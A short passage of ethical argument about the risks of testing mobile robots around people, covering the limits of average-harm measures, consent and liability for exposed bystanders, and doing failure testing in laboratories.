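The operator gains from a faster robot, but the robot may hit a visitor. A limit on average harm per episode does not reflect this difference, because the injured person suffers all the harm from one episode, however safe the others were. Early tests should therefore take place where only the operator's equipment is at risk. Before the robot drives among other people, they or their representatives should have a say in how much risk is acceptable, and the operator should have agreed to pay for any harm. If a manufacturer uses failures in one building to improve a whole fleet, the people in that building take a risk for everyone else's benefit, which is another reason to cause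 those failures in a laboratory first.
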